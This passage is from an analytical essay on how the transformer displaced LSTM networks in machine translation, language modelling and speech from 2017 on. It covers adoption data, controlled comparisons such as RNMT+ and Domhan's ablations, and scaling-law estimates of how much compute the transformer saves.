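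The speed of the switch is good evidence that the transformer worked for many teams, in many languages, and was easy to try, but poor evidence of how large its advantage was. A team would have had reason to switch for half a BLEU point if switching took only a week. It might also have switched because its strongest rivals had, or because its toolkit now came with a good transformer recipe. By 2019 more than 30% of the polled teams used Marian, and between 14% and 18% used each of fairseq, OpenNMT-py, Tensor2Tensor and Sockeye. With so few toolkits in use, a well-tuned recipe in one of them could reach dozens of teams at once.

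The competition results don't show how large the advantage was either, because the entrants differed in much more than architecture. NiuTrans, a Chinese team, started from a base transformer with back-translation in 2018 and gained another 2.3 to 3.8 BLEU points from variations in the network, larger ensembles, reranking and corrections to the output. Even the low end of that range exceeds the two points by which the original transformer beat the best earlier ensemble on German. Karlsruhe gained 1.2 points from fitting a model four times larger onto one GPU and 0.8 points from adding data collected from the web. Any of these changes may explain why a transformer outranked a recurrent system in 2018.

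### Translation products

At least one company adopted the transformer nearly as fast as researchers did. In July 2018, 13 months after the transformer paper, ModernMT was already selling a translation system built on one, and it entered that system in a translation competition. The system was a single transformer of the "big" size, trained on about 100 million sentence pairs, some of them proprietary. It produced each translation in a single pass, without the ensembles and reranking that many competition teams used. Commercial services have good reason to avoid those methods, since every additional model adds to the cost of each request.

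Researchers may have adopted the transformer unusually quickly, but Google Translate took longer, switching at about the same pace as it had earlier adopted recurrent translation. Caswell and Liang (*Recent Advances in Google Translate*, June 2020) announced that Google had replaced GNMT, its LSTM translator from 2016, as part of a set of changes over the preceding year. The replacement came about two to three years after Google's own researchers published the transformer. GNMT had entered the product two years after the first LSTM translators and the attention mechanism appeared in 2014.

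The new system was also only half a transformer, with a transformer encoder to read the source sentence and a recurrent decoder to write the translation. According to Caswell and Liang, Google combined the two because its experiments suggested that most of the transformer's gain in quality came from the encoder, and that the transformer decoder was not significantly better than a recurrent one. The recurrent decoder was also much faster when translating.

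Transformer and recurrent decoders both generate a translation word by word, but for each new word a transformer decoder must look up stored keys and values for every earlier one, while a recurrent decoder only updates its state. A transformer encoder avoids this problem because it has the whole source sentence from the start. Translation speed can matter more than training speed for a service that translates far more text than it trains on.

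Google's researchers had tested hybrid models by April 2018, when *The Best of Both Worlds* reported that the hybrids outperformed RNMT+, an improved recurrent translator, on both of the paper's data sets. The service therefore adopted this design one to two years after the research was published. Meanwhile, most competition teams had adopted the whole transformer, both encoder and decoder. If Google's finding held for their data too, half of what they adopted made little difference to quality, which is another reason to be careful about inferring an advantage from adoption figures.

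The improvement in Google Translate cannot be used to measure the architecture's effect either. The average score rose by 5 BLEU points across more than 100 languages, which Caswell and Liang describe as comparable to the gain from moving from phrase-based to neural translation in 2016. But Google had also built a new system for collecting text from the web, trained on progressively cleaner data, added back-translation and begun to train one giant model on all the languages together. The 50 languages with the least data gained 7 points on average. Back-translation and the shared model were particularly useful for those languages, so a substantial part of the total gain probably came from these two changes rather than the new encoder.

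Google's search engine adopted a transformer sooner. In October 2019 it began using a transformer called BERT, which Google had published a year earlier. BERT reads text and does not generate it, so the slow decoder was not an obstacle.

### Language models from 2017 to 2020

Language modelling had no similar yearly competition, but a handful of widely used models show how the switch unfolded. The parameter counts are for the largest version of each model. The count for the sentiment neuron is calculated from the sizes of its layers.

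| Date | Model | Developer | Architecture | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Sentiment neuron | OpenAI | LSTM variant, one layer | about 85 million |
| February 2018 | ELMo | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington | LSTM, two layers in each direction | 94 million |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | Transformer, 12 layers | 117 million |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | Transformer, 24 layers | 340 million |
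| January 2019 | Transformer-XL | Carnegie Mellon University, Google | Transformer with memory of earlier segments | about 800 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Transformer, 48 layers | 1.5 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Transformer, 96 layers | 175 billion |

OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took a month on four GPUs. A single unit in the network, which became known as the sentiment neuron, turned out to track whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews as either. This encouraged the idea that a model trained only to predict text picks up abilities useful for other tasks.

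ELMo applied the idea more broadly. It consisted of two LSTM language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and researchers fed its internal states into their own systems to represent each word in context. In early 2018, eight months after the transformer paper, it improved on the best previous results in six language tasks, so LSTMs were evidently still good enough to produce a leading result.

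GPT-1 followed four months later. OpenAI trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, then adapted the whole network to each task with a little further training. GPT-1 did better on average than a version that used an LSTM. BERT, which Google published that October, learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. Researchers soon used it where they had used ELMo. Transformer-XL predicted the next token and carried stored states from one segment of text to the next, a limited form of recurrence that let it use much more context than a standard transformer.

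The first three models in the table are close in size. GPT-1, OpenAI's first transformer language model, was only about 1.4 times as large as the company's last prominent recurrent one. GPT-2 followed eight months later at 13 times the size of GPT-1, and GPT-3 came 15 months after that at more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. This order fits the view that the transformer's main benefit was to make scaling worthwhile, but it doesn't establish it. OpenAI's budget was also growing, and large recurrent networks were already possible. Google trained an LSTM language model with about a billion parameters in 2016, although most of them were in the output layer, which covered a vocabulary of roughly 800,000 words.

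Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2014 LSTM translation paper and worked on the sentiment neuron, recalled in a 2023 interview that he saw the transformer's importance the day after the paper came out. He said it was clear that the design addressed recurrent networks' difficulty in learning long-range relations, and that the team working on what became GPT switched right away. He was speaking almost six years later, after the GPT models had become well-known successes, and people tend to remember having been certain about decisions that turned out well. The dates are at least consistent with his account, since OpenAI published GPT-1 a year after the transformer paper.

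### Speech recognition and game-playing systems

Sutskever's recollection does not describe OpenAI as a whole. In June 2018, the month it published GPT-1, the company began the main training run of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. The core of the network was a single LSTM layer with 4,096 units, the same number as in the model that contained the sentiment neuron. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

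The system made about 20,000 decisions in sequence during a game of Dota 2. An LSTM's state stays the same size throughout a game, while full self-attention would compare each moment with all the earlier ones. Training also lasted ten months, and OpenAI repeatedly transferred the trained weights into revised versions of the network to avoid starting over. Replacing the LSTM would have meant discarding much of that training. A translation team that retrained from scratch every year could change architectures without a comparable loss.

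DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, used a transformer to relate the visible units on the map to one another and a deep LSTM to carry information from one moment to the next. It beat a leading professional player in December 2018 and reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, by October 2019. That same month, DeepMind researchers reported that standard transformers were difficult to train by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Adding gates to the transformer made training stable and produced better results than LSTMs on tasks that depend on memory. The obstacle in reinforcement learning was therefore at least partly technical, and researchers needed more than two years to find a remedy.

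Speech recognisers on phones also had to write out words while the user was still speaking. In March 2019 Google introduced one that ran entirely on its Pixel phones, built from LSTM layers and compressed to 80 megabytes. An LSTM suits live transcription because it processes sound in the order it arrives. Ordinary self-attention in an encoder also draws on later positions, so it would have to wait for the end of the sentence unless the designers limited how many later positions it could use.

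Attention reached speech recognition through another hybrid. In May 2020 Google researchers published the Conformer, whose encoder combined self-attention with convolution and whose decoder was a single LSTM layer. Google Translate adopted much the same split between encoder and decoder at about that time.

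## Like-for-like comparisons at a fixed size

In 2018 and 2019, several groups tried to separate the effect of the transformer's architecture from that of its training methods. They trained recurrent networks with the transformer's methods, or replaced one part of a transformer at a time, and kept the data and network size as equal as they could. In translation, most of the transformer's lead in quality disappeared. In language modelling, a well-tuned LSTM nearly matched a transformer on a small dataset but fell far behind on larger ones.

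### An LSTM translator with newer training methods

For *The Best of Both Worlds*, Google researchers updated GNMT to create RNMT+. All six of its encoder layers read the sentence in both directions, whereas GNMT had only one such layer. The researchers also added four techniques that had arrived with newer designs:

- multi-head attention, with four lookups into the source sentence instead of one
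- layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer to a standard mean and spread
- label smoothing, which trains the model to leave some probability for words other than the correct one
- synchronous training, in which all the GPUs finish a step before the weights change, with small changes at first and larger ones once training is under way

They trained RNMT+, the transformer and ConvS2S on the same German and French data, prepared the same way. Two of the researchers, Llion Jones and Niki Parmar, had also co-written the transformer paper, so the transformer they trained was probably not a weak one. GPU-hours in the table are the number of GPUs multiplied by the training time. The GNMT scores are the published ones without reinforcement learning.

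| System | Parameters | German BLEU | French BLEU | German GPU-hours | French GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | – | 24.67 | 38.95 | – | – |
| ConvS2S | 263 million | 25.01 | 39.49 | 640 | 14,016 |
| Transformer, base | 93 million | 27.26 | 39.43 | 272 | 1,440 |
| Transformer, big | 375 million | 27.94 | 40.73 | 768 | 1,920 |
| RNMT+ | 379 million | 28.49 | 41.00 | 1,280 | 3,840 |

The big transformer scored lower here than in the paper by Vaswani and colleagues, partly because Google's researchers reported the average of 21 successive evaluations and did not average the weights of several saved models. They also did not tidy the output's punctuation and word boundaries, a step that would have added about 0.6 points.

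RNMT+ beat the big transformer by 0.6 points on German and 0.3 on French. The French lead is too small to mean much, since the best of eight identical GNMT runs had beaten their average by 0.4. RNMT+ improved on GNMT much more clearly, by 3.8 points on German and 2.1 on French. The big transformer had beaten GNMT by 3.3 and 1.8 points, so an updated LSTM translator closed the whole gap. The larger encoder probably accounts for some of the improvement, and the training techniques for the rest.

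Training RNMT+ took about 1.7 times as much GPU time as training the big transformer on German and twice as much on French, but slightly fewer FLOPs. For a sentence pair with 50 tokens on each side, one pass through RNMT+ took 28.1 billion operations, compared with 31.2 billion for the big transformer, and the two models saw about the same number of training examples. Each GPU processed only 30 examples per second with RNMT+, versus 50 with the transformer, as one would expect because RNMT+ has to work through a sentence in order. At this size, the transformer reduced training time but didn't improve quality.

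The researchers also removed the techniques one at a time on French. RNMT+ lost 0.7 points without label smoothing, 0.6 without multi-head attention and 1.3 without synchronous training. The transformer lost 0.2 points without label smoothing and 0.9 without multi-head attention, and its training broke down without synchronous training. Neither model could train without layer normalisation unless the researchers retuned other settings. The techniques affect one another, so the losses can't be added up, but each is large compared with the gaps between the leading systems of 2017.

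### Replacing one part of the network at a time

Besides self-attention, the transformer has a feed-forward network in every layer. Every decoder layer also attends to the source sentence, whereas LSTM translators usually did so only once per word. In *How Much Attention Do You Need?*, Domhan (2018), working at Amazon, separated the effects of these features by adding them one after another to an LSTM translator. He gave every version six encoder and six decoder layers and usually trained each three times. The data were English-to-German TED talks, Latvian-to-English text and English-to-German news.

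| Version | TED talks, 200,000 pairs | Latvian, 4.5 million pairs | German, 5.9 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple LSTM translator | 22.8 | 15.2 | 23.8 |
| + multi-head attention | 23.7 | 16.0 | 24.4 |
| + position codes and layer normalisation | 23.7 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| + attention to the source in every decoder layer | 24.4 | 17.0 | 25.5 |
| + feed-forward networks | 25.1 | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| Transformer | 25.4 | 18.5 | 27.6 |

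The last LSTM version is a transformer with an LSTM in place of each self-attention layer. On German, it closed 2.9 points of the 3.8-point gap between the simple LSTM translator and the transformer, mostly through the feed-forward networks and the repeated attention to the source. The remaining 0.9 points are a reasonable estimate of what self-attention added at this size.

Self-attention's share of the gap depends on the starting point, however. Domhan also trained a more conventional LSTM translator, whose decoder received its own previous output as an additional input, and it scored 25.5 on German. The transformer's other features closed only 1.2 points of the 2.1-point gap from that baseline, which leaves about 40% to self-attention instead of a quarter.

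He also tested the encoder and decoder separately. Replacing self-attention with an LSTM in the decoder alone lowered the German score from 27.6 to 27.4. Replacing it in the encoder alone lowered the score to 27.2, and replacing it in both lowered it to 26.7. On Latvian, an LSTM decoder made no measurable difference, while an LSTM encoder lowered the score by half a point. But on the TED talks, the version with an LSTM encoder scored slightly higher than the full transformer.

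In the most extreme version, Domhan removed the decoder's self-attention without replacing it. The decoder could use only the previous word, its position and the source sentence. It still scored 25.3 on German, nearly as high as the conventional LSTM translator.

The hybrids in *The Best of Both Worlds* gave a similar result on French. A transformer encoder with an RNMT+ decoder scored 41.12, slightly more than either pure design, while the reverse combination scored 39.92. Models with both kinds of encoder scored about 41.7, whether the transformer layers were stacked on an LSTM encoder or ran beside it. These results support Google Translate's later choice of a transformer encoder and a recurrent decoder.

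### Long-distance agreement and ambiguous words

BLEU is a poor test of whether the transformer's shorter paths between words make long-range relations easier to learn. In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly. They gave each model a source sentence with a correct translation and one or more altered translations, and counted how often the model assigned the highest probability to the correct one.

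One test changed the number of a German verb, so that "the plan will be approved" had the plural *werden* instead of the singular *wird*. To choose correctly, the model had to connect the verb with its subject, and the main comparison used sentences in which the two were more than ten words apart. The other test used ambiguous words such as *Schlange*, which can mean a snake or a queue of people, and the model had to choose the meaning that fitted the sentence.

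Tang and colleagues first compared eight-layer models trained with the same toolkit. After publication, they repeated the tests with six-layer models in Domhan's configuration, which gave the LSTM the transformer's other features.

| Test | LSTM, first run | Transformer, first run | LSTM, updated | Transformer, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, BLEU | 25.1 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 27.4 |
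| Verb agreement beyond ten words | 95.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| Ambiguous words, German to English | 84.0% | 90.3% | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Ambiguous words, German to French | 72.2% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 76.8% |

The subject-verb agreement results don't support the argument about short paths. The updated LSTM did as well as the transformer. Even in the first round, a deeper LSTM from another toolkit matched or beat the transformer when subject and verb were 13 or more words apart. The convolutional network scored only 85% in both rounds, although its paths were also shorter than the LSTM's.

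The transformer's advantage was larger on ambiguous words, at 6.3 percentage points for German to English. It shrank to 1.0 point with the updated models. The LSTM gained 4.1 points, but the transformer also lost 1.2, so the narrower gap slightly overstates how much the LSTM improved. The transformer still led in both language pairs.

Poor settings could also make the transformer look worse than it was. Another group had found that LSTMs handled agreement better than transformers. Tang and colleagues got a similar result when they copied that group's settings, with a small network and about 135,000 sentence pairs. The LSTM scored 77.7% on long-distance agreement, and a transformer with two attention heads scored 71.9%. With eight heads the transformer reached 75.3%, but its BLEU score hardly changed, so a team tuning for BLEU would have had little reason to notice the problem.

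These tests involve relations within a sentence, and an LSTM can evidently keep track of whether a subject is singular or plural across 15 or 20 words. The tests provide little evidence about relations across several paragraphs, where a fixed-size state should be a greater handicap. Language models provide better evidence about those longer relations.

### Language models on small and large datasets

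OpenAI's 2018 comparison was less evenly matched than those in translation. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced GPT-1, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM and kept the rest of the procedure. The average score across their language tasks fell by 5.6 points. Skipping the initial training on books lowered it by 14.8 points. The LSTM had a single layer of 2,048 units and the transformer had 12 layers, so part of the 5.6 points may reflect depth. The researchers were testing whether their method needed a transformer, and did not try to find the best LSTM for it.

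Other researchers had put much more work into LSTMs. In July 2017, a month after the transformer paper, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* used automated searches for good training settings and found that a standard LSTM could beat newer recurrent designs. Merity, Keskar and Socher's *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) also kept the standard LSTM and improved how it was trained, mainly by using several forms of dropout and averaging the weights from different points in training.

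The effect is easiest to see on Penn Treebank, a collection of about one million words that researchers had used for many years. In 2016, an LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 73.2. Merity, Keskar and Socher reached 58.8 with an LSTM of the same size in 2017, and Melis and others lowered that to 55.3 in 2018 by further tuning dropout. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, January 2019) reported 54.5 for a transformer of the same size. Two years of work on LSTMs had reduced the loss by 0.28, and the change to a transformer reduced it by another 0.01.

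An LSTM with a more flexible output layer scored 54.4, slightly better than Transformer-XL, but it had an extra round of training that Transformer-XL did not. To do well on so little text, Dai and colleagues trained Transformer-XL with a form of dropout and weight averaging, as Merity, Keskar and Socher had done with an LSTM.

The gap was much larger on larger datasets. The last column is the difference in loss, calculated from the two perplexities.

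| Dataset | Recurrent network | Perplexity | Transformer-XL | Perplexity | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 1 million words | LSTM, 24 million parameters | 55.3 | 24 million parameters | 54.5 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103, 103 million words | QRNN, 151 million parameters | 33.0 | 151 million parameters | 24.0 | 0.32 |
| One Billion Word | LSTM, 1.04 billion parameters | 30.0 | 460 million parameters | 23.5 | 0.24 |

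The QRNN is a simplified recurrent network that does much of its computation by convolution. The LSTM in the last row dates from 2016, so Transformer-XL benefited from almost three years of better training methods in that comparison, but it also had fewer than half as many parameters. On enwik8, 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, an LSTM variant with 46 million parameters scored 1.24 bits per character (the loss in base 2, per character instead of per word). An ordinary transformer with 44 million parameters scored 1.11, and Transformer-XL with 41 million scored 1.06.

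Later work on recurrent networks narrowed the gap on enwik8 in 2019, years before the LSTM revivals of 2024 to 2026. *Mogrifier LSTM* let the LSTM's input and its previous output adjust each other before each step, and also reported better results on Penn Treebank. Merity's *Single Headed Attention RNN* combined an LSTM with a single attention head and came close to the leading transformers on enwik8 after about a day of training on one GPU. Because that model uses attention, its result is better evidence against the need for many heads and layers of self-attention than for the LSTM by itself.

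### How much earlier text each design could use

If the LSTM's fixed-size state was the problem, transformers should have used more of the preceding text. Dai and colleagues measured this on WikiText-103 by lengthening each model's context until more text no longer reduced the loss by at least a set amount. They measured the gain against the best short-context result among models of the same size, since a model that already predicts well has less room to improve.

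Across all words, the LSTM benefited from about 200 words of context, the QRNN from 300 and Transformer-XL from 700. On the hardest tenth, the figures were 400, 500 and 900 respectively. This supports the view that recurrent networks lost information that was still useful.

The ordinary transformer scored 128 words on this test, worse than the LSTM. Dai and colleagues had trained it on separate segments of that length, a common way to limit memory use, so it could not draw on earlier text. Transformer-XL avoided this limit because its attention also covered stored states from earlier segments. Training signals did not pass back into these states, which reduced the computation needed. Transformer-XL also needed a position code based on the distance between two words, because the old code gave the third word of every segment the same position.

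At 128 million parameters, the ordinary transformer had a perplexity of about 31 on WikiText-103 and Transformer-XL had 26.8. The larger QRNN, with 151 million, had 33.0. The ordinary transformer therefore did slightly better than the QRNN despite using much less context, and much of Transformer-XL's lead over the QRNN came from its longer memory and new position encoding, though longer training segments could also have helped. A transformer without that memory, but with 247 million parameters and a different treatment of rare words, reached 20.5.

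Long memory can't explain the whole advantage, however. The sentences in One Billion Word are shuffled, so earlier sentences contain nothing useful, yet Transformer-XL beat the older LSTM there by 0.24 in loss. Even on this dataset, the stored states improved perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2 in a smaller test model. Dai and colleagues attributed this improvement to the first words of each segment, which an ordinary transformer has to predict with almost no context because segments begin at arbitrary points.

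### Why one size is not enough

Most of these experiments compared one recurrent network with one transformer of similar size. That is a sensible way to find out which features matter, but it can't show how the gap between the two designs changes with compute, because a single training run gives only one point on a design's scaling curve.

As an invented example, suppose that the old design has a reducible loss of 2.0 at some amount of compute and the new one has 1.9. Suppose also that the old design's exponent is 0.1. The same measurement is compatible with very different results at 1,000 times the compute:

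| New design's exponent | Old design's reducible loss at 1,000 times the compute | New design's reducible loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 14 |

In the first row, the old design overtakes the new one, and in the last, the new design's small lead becomes a fourteenfold saving. A tie between RNMT+ and the big transformer at about 375 million parameters is therefore compatible with either a large difference or no difference at the size of GPT-3.

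Some of the experiments varied the amount of data, but they don't establish that the gap grows with it. In Domhan's tests, the final LSTM version trailed the transformer by 0.3 BLEU points on 200,000 sentence pairs, 0.7 on 4.5 million and 0.9 on 5.9 million. However, the datasets also differed in language or type of text, and a BLEU point is harder to gain at some scores than at others. The language-modelling results have the same weakness. The Penn Treebank and WikiText-103 experiments differed in type of text and model size as well as amount of data, and researchers had spent far longer tuning LSTMs for Penn Treebank.

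Tang and colleagues came closer to a fair test, because they trained the same two eight-layer designs on about 135,000 sentence pairs and on 5.9 million. On the small set, the LSTM had a perplexity of 47.8 and the transformer 44.6. On the large set, the figures were 6.1 and 4.5. The transformer's lead in loss therefore grew from 0.07 to 0.30. But when they trained an updated LSTM on the same 5.9 million pairs, its perplexity was 4.9 against 4.7 for its transformer counterpart, a difference in loss of only 0.04. Most of the apparent growth may therefore have come from the older LSTM design making poor use of additional data. They did not train the updated pair on the small set, so we can't tell from their results whether the transformer's 0.04 lead was growing, shrinking or stable as the data increased. To find out, researchers had to train both designs at many sizes and fit a curve to each.

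## Scaling experiments: how the gap changes with compute

Scaling experiments on LSTMs and transformers have varied the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the training compute. Those that varied data found almost no difference in slope between architectures. Two experiments, one on speech and one on text, varied compute, and in both the transformer improved faster as compute increased. On text, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM needs roughly seven times as much compute to match a transformer at small budgets, and several hundred times as much at 2023 budgets. Most of that range is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

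### More training data

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training data grows. Their group at Baidu trained leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of their data, roughly doubling the amount each time. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time. Error fell along a power law in all four fields, including for LSTM language models, with exponents usually between 0.07 and 0.35.

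The translation model was an LSTM with attention, and its full training set had 4.5 million German-English sentence pairs. At fixed sizes of 17 million and 48 million parameters, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30, but levelled off as each network ran out of capacity. When the researchers picked the best model size for each amount of data, the exponent was about 0.128. At that rate, doubling the data cuts the error by 8.5%, and halving the error takes about 225 times as much data.

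Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture lowers the error but leaves the exponent unchanged. If that held for the transformer, its advantage over the LSTM would be the same at every scale. But the evidence was thin. They tested six models in four fields, so they compared architectures in two fields at most, and in translation they trained only the LSTM.

A later experiment did put an LSTM and a transformer side by side. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained three kinds of English-to-German translator on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One was a standard transformer. Another had a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder, and the last was a transformer without a separate encoder, trained as a language model. Each had about 300 million parameters. They fitted the loss with

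$$L(D) = \alpha\,(D^{-1} + K)^{p}$$

where $D$ is the number of sentence pairs and $K$ reflects the model's limited capacity. While data is scarce, $K$ hardly matters and the loss falls as $D^{-p}$, with $p$ about a quarter. A single value of $p$ fitted all three designs, and a test of the first two on Chinese-to-English gave the same result.

When two designs share an exponent $p$, the worse one can match the better one with a fixed multiple of its data, $(\alpha_1/\alpha_2)^{1/p}$. At $p = 1/4$, a design whose $\alpha$ is 5% higher needs 22% more data, whether the better design uses a million sentence pairs or a hundred million.

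This result is good evidence about the LSTM decoder but weak evidence about the LSTM as a whole. The hybrid kept the transformer's encoder, and earlier comparisons at a fixed size had already shown that the decoder mattered less than the encoder. Bansal and colleagues warn that they don't know whether their result would hold for very different architectures.

### More parameters

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper that became the standard reference on how language models scale, compared transformers and LSTMs by parameter count. Its transformers ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the vectors that represent tokens and positions. Both designs trained on the same text, about 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, in contexts of 1,024 tokens.

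LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. This fits measurements by Dai and colleagues, in which an LSTM gained nothing noticeable from text more than about 200 words back. A transformer's loss kept falling with position in the context, roughly as a power law, and fell faster in larger models. The average gap therefore grows with context length, since a longer context contains more of the later tokens.

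The tie on early tokens may make the LSTM look better than it is. Kaplan and colleagues also trained transformers on contexts of only eight tokens. Even modest-sized ones beat the largest 1,024-token models on the very first tokens, because they could use all their capacity on those tokens. An LSTM that makes little use of distant text may likewise have more capacity left for nearby text.

A comparison by parameters can mislead if one design uses its parameters more often than the other. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers which apply the same layer repeatedly did slightly better than ordinary ones per parameter but slightly worse per FLOP. This matters little for LSTMs, because they use each weight about once per token, as transformers do. A bigger limitation is that the paper fitted scaling exponents to its transformers but reported none for the LSTMs. Its results therefore show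 where in a text the transformer is better, but not how quickly its lead grows with compute.

### More compute

In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) measured how the gap between LSTMs and transformers changes with compute for speech. They worked at Amazon Alexa and had 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in homes. Their models received the sound as 100 short slices per second and learned to predict the next slices. The LSTMs had residual connections and layer normalisation, which made them more modern than a plain LSTM. Droppo and Elibol first searched for the best shape for each design and found that LSTMs worked best wide and shallow, and transformers narrower and deeper. They then trained models of different sizes for 300,000 updates each and fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each level of compute.

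The LSTM's scaling exponent was 0.167 and the transformer's was 0.197. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to overtake them if both trends continued. Both curves approached the same irreducible loss, 0.306, which suggests that this floor comes from the data rather than the network.

Droppo and Elibol gave no margins of error for the two exponents, and their figure for the irreducible loss, 0.316, is an estimate from another part of the same work. They also measured loss as the absolute error in predicted sound, which is a different quantity from a language model's loss.

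Gundlach and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on text. They trained three designs on C4, a collection of web pages:

- a one-layer LSTM, with most settings taken from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, the 2017 work that had tuned LSTMs so thoroughly
- a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 design
- a modern transformer, with newer position codes, normalisation, activation functions and learning-rate schedule

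The LSTMs had between 1.6 and 20.5 million parameters and the transformers between 1.6 and 29 million. All used 128-token sequences and 40 training tokens per parameter. For each design, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and used the results to set the learning rate in the main runs. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at $10^{16}$ FLOPs and above.

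The table gives the exponents from both studies. The last two columns follow from the exponents.

| Data | Design | Exponent | Cut in reducible loss from doubling compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | LSTM | 0.167 | 10.9% | 64 times |
| Speech | Transformer | 0.197 | 12.7% | 34 times |
| Text | LSTM | 0.067 | 4.5% | 31,000 times |
| Text | Retro transformer | 0.089 | 6.0% | 2,400 times |
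| Text | Modern transformer | 0.093 | 6.2% | 1,700 times |

Exponents for speech and text aren't comparable because the data and the loss differ, but within each study the transformer has the larger exponent. On text, most of the difference comes from the move from the LSTM to the retro transformer, which raised the exponent by 0.022. Changes to the transformer since 2017 raised it by only another 0.004.

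### The gain from the fitted curves

With the earlier formula for the compute-equivalent gain, $f(C) = (A/B)^{1/b}\,C^{1-a/b}$, the fitted curves give a saving at any level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues' fits give $A = 39.7$ and $a = 0.067$ for the LSTM, and $B = 86.2$ and $b = 0.093$ for the modern transformer. Therefore

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{39.7}{86.2}\right)^{1/0.093} C^{\,1-0.067/0.093} \approx \frac{C^{0.28}}{4{,}200}$$

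Here $C$ is the LSTM's compute. The transformer has a larger coefficient, which would put it behind at tiny budgets, but its larger exponent puts it ahead in the range that matters.

| LSTM's compute, FLOPs | LSTM's reducible loss | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 3.36 | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 7 |
| $10^{18}$ | 2.47 | $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ | 26 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.81 | $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ | 94 |
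| $10^{22}$ | 1.33 | $3.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 340 |

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. On the retro transformer's curve, the gain rises more slowly, from about 22 at $10^{18}$ FLOPs to 70 at $10^{20}$ and 220 at $10^{22}$. Droppo and Elibol's exponents imply an even slower rise, by a factor of 1.4 for each tenfold increase. All these values are approximate. Gundlach and colleagues round their exponents to three decimal places, which alone can shift the gain at $10^{18}$ FLOPs by a quarter or more.

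Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. They put the transformer's gain at about 77-fold for 2017 levels of compute, slightly above the 60-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed to the switch.

For 2023, they set the compute at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs and put the gain at 352. This is close to the 340 in the table but appears to measure something else. The function $f(C)$ is how many times less compute a transformer would need to match an LSTM trained with compute $C$. The 352 is apparently how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with $C$, which is larger because the LSTM's curve is flatter. By the rounded fits, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times the compute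 to match a retro transformer trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs.

The published figure is lower because it assumes that developers used their compute less effectively. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most additional compute into larger models and little into more data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that model size and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the older advice would have reduced the effectiveness of compute by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. Dividing 1,400 by 3.7 gives about 380, close to their published figure of 352.

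The fitted curves suggest that the transformer overtook the LSTM at about $9 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs. GNMT alone used $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs on German, more than two million times as much. If this is right, training runs had passed the crossing point long before 2017, and the transformer's arrival should have brought a sudden gain as well as a steeper slope. Even then, a 77-fold reduction in compute equals only about three years of compute growth at 4.1 times a year. The crossing point is a rough guess, since it lies a thousandfold below the range of the fit, and on speech the LSTMs were still ahead at the small end of the range that Droppo and Elibol tested.

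In the translation experiments, the transformer used between a fifth and a sixth of the compute of the best single recurrent translator of 2017, far short of a 77-fold saving, and it saved nothing over Google's updated translator of 2018. One likely reason for the smaller saving is that those recurrent translators had attention, several layers and residual connections, while the LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues had none. Another is that translators work on single sentences, and Kaplan and colleagues found LSTMs weak mainly on tokens that come after a lot of text. A 77-fold saving is therefore more plausible over plain LSTMs in language modelling than over the systems that the transformer displaced in translation.

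### The choice of reference model

When a method's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that have mixture-of-experts layers, like the MoE translator. The design stays the same, but the compute budget grows every year. They assume that the layers make these models twice as efficient as dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token. That advantage stays twofold, so progress measured against dense transformers is zero. But the models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, which over six years would look like a nineteenfold improvement in methods.

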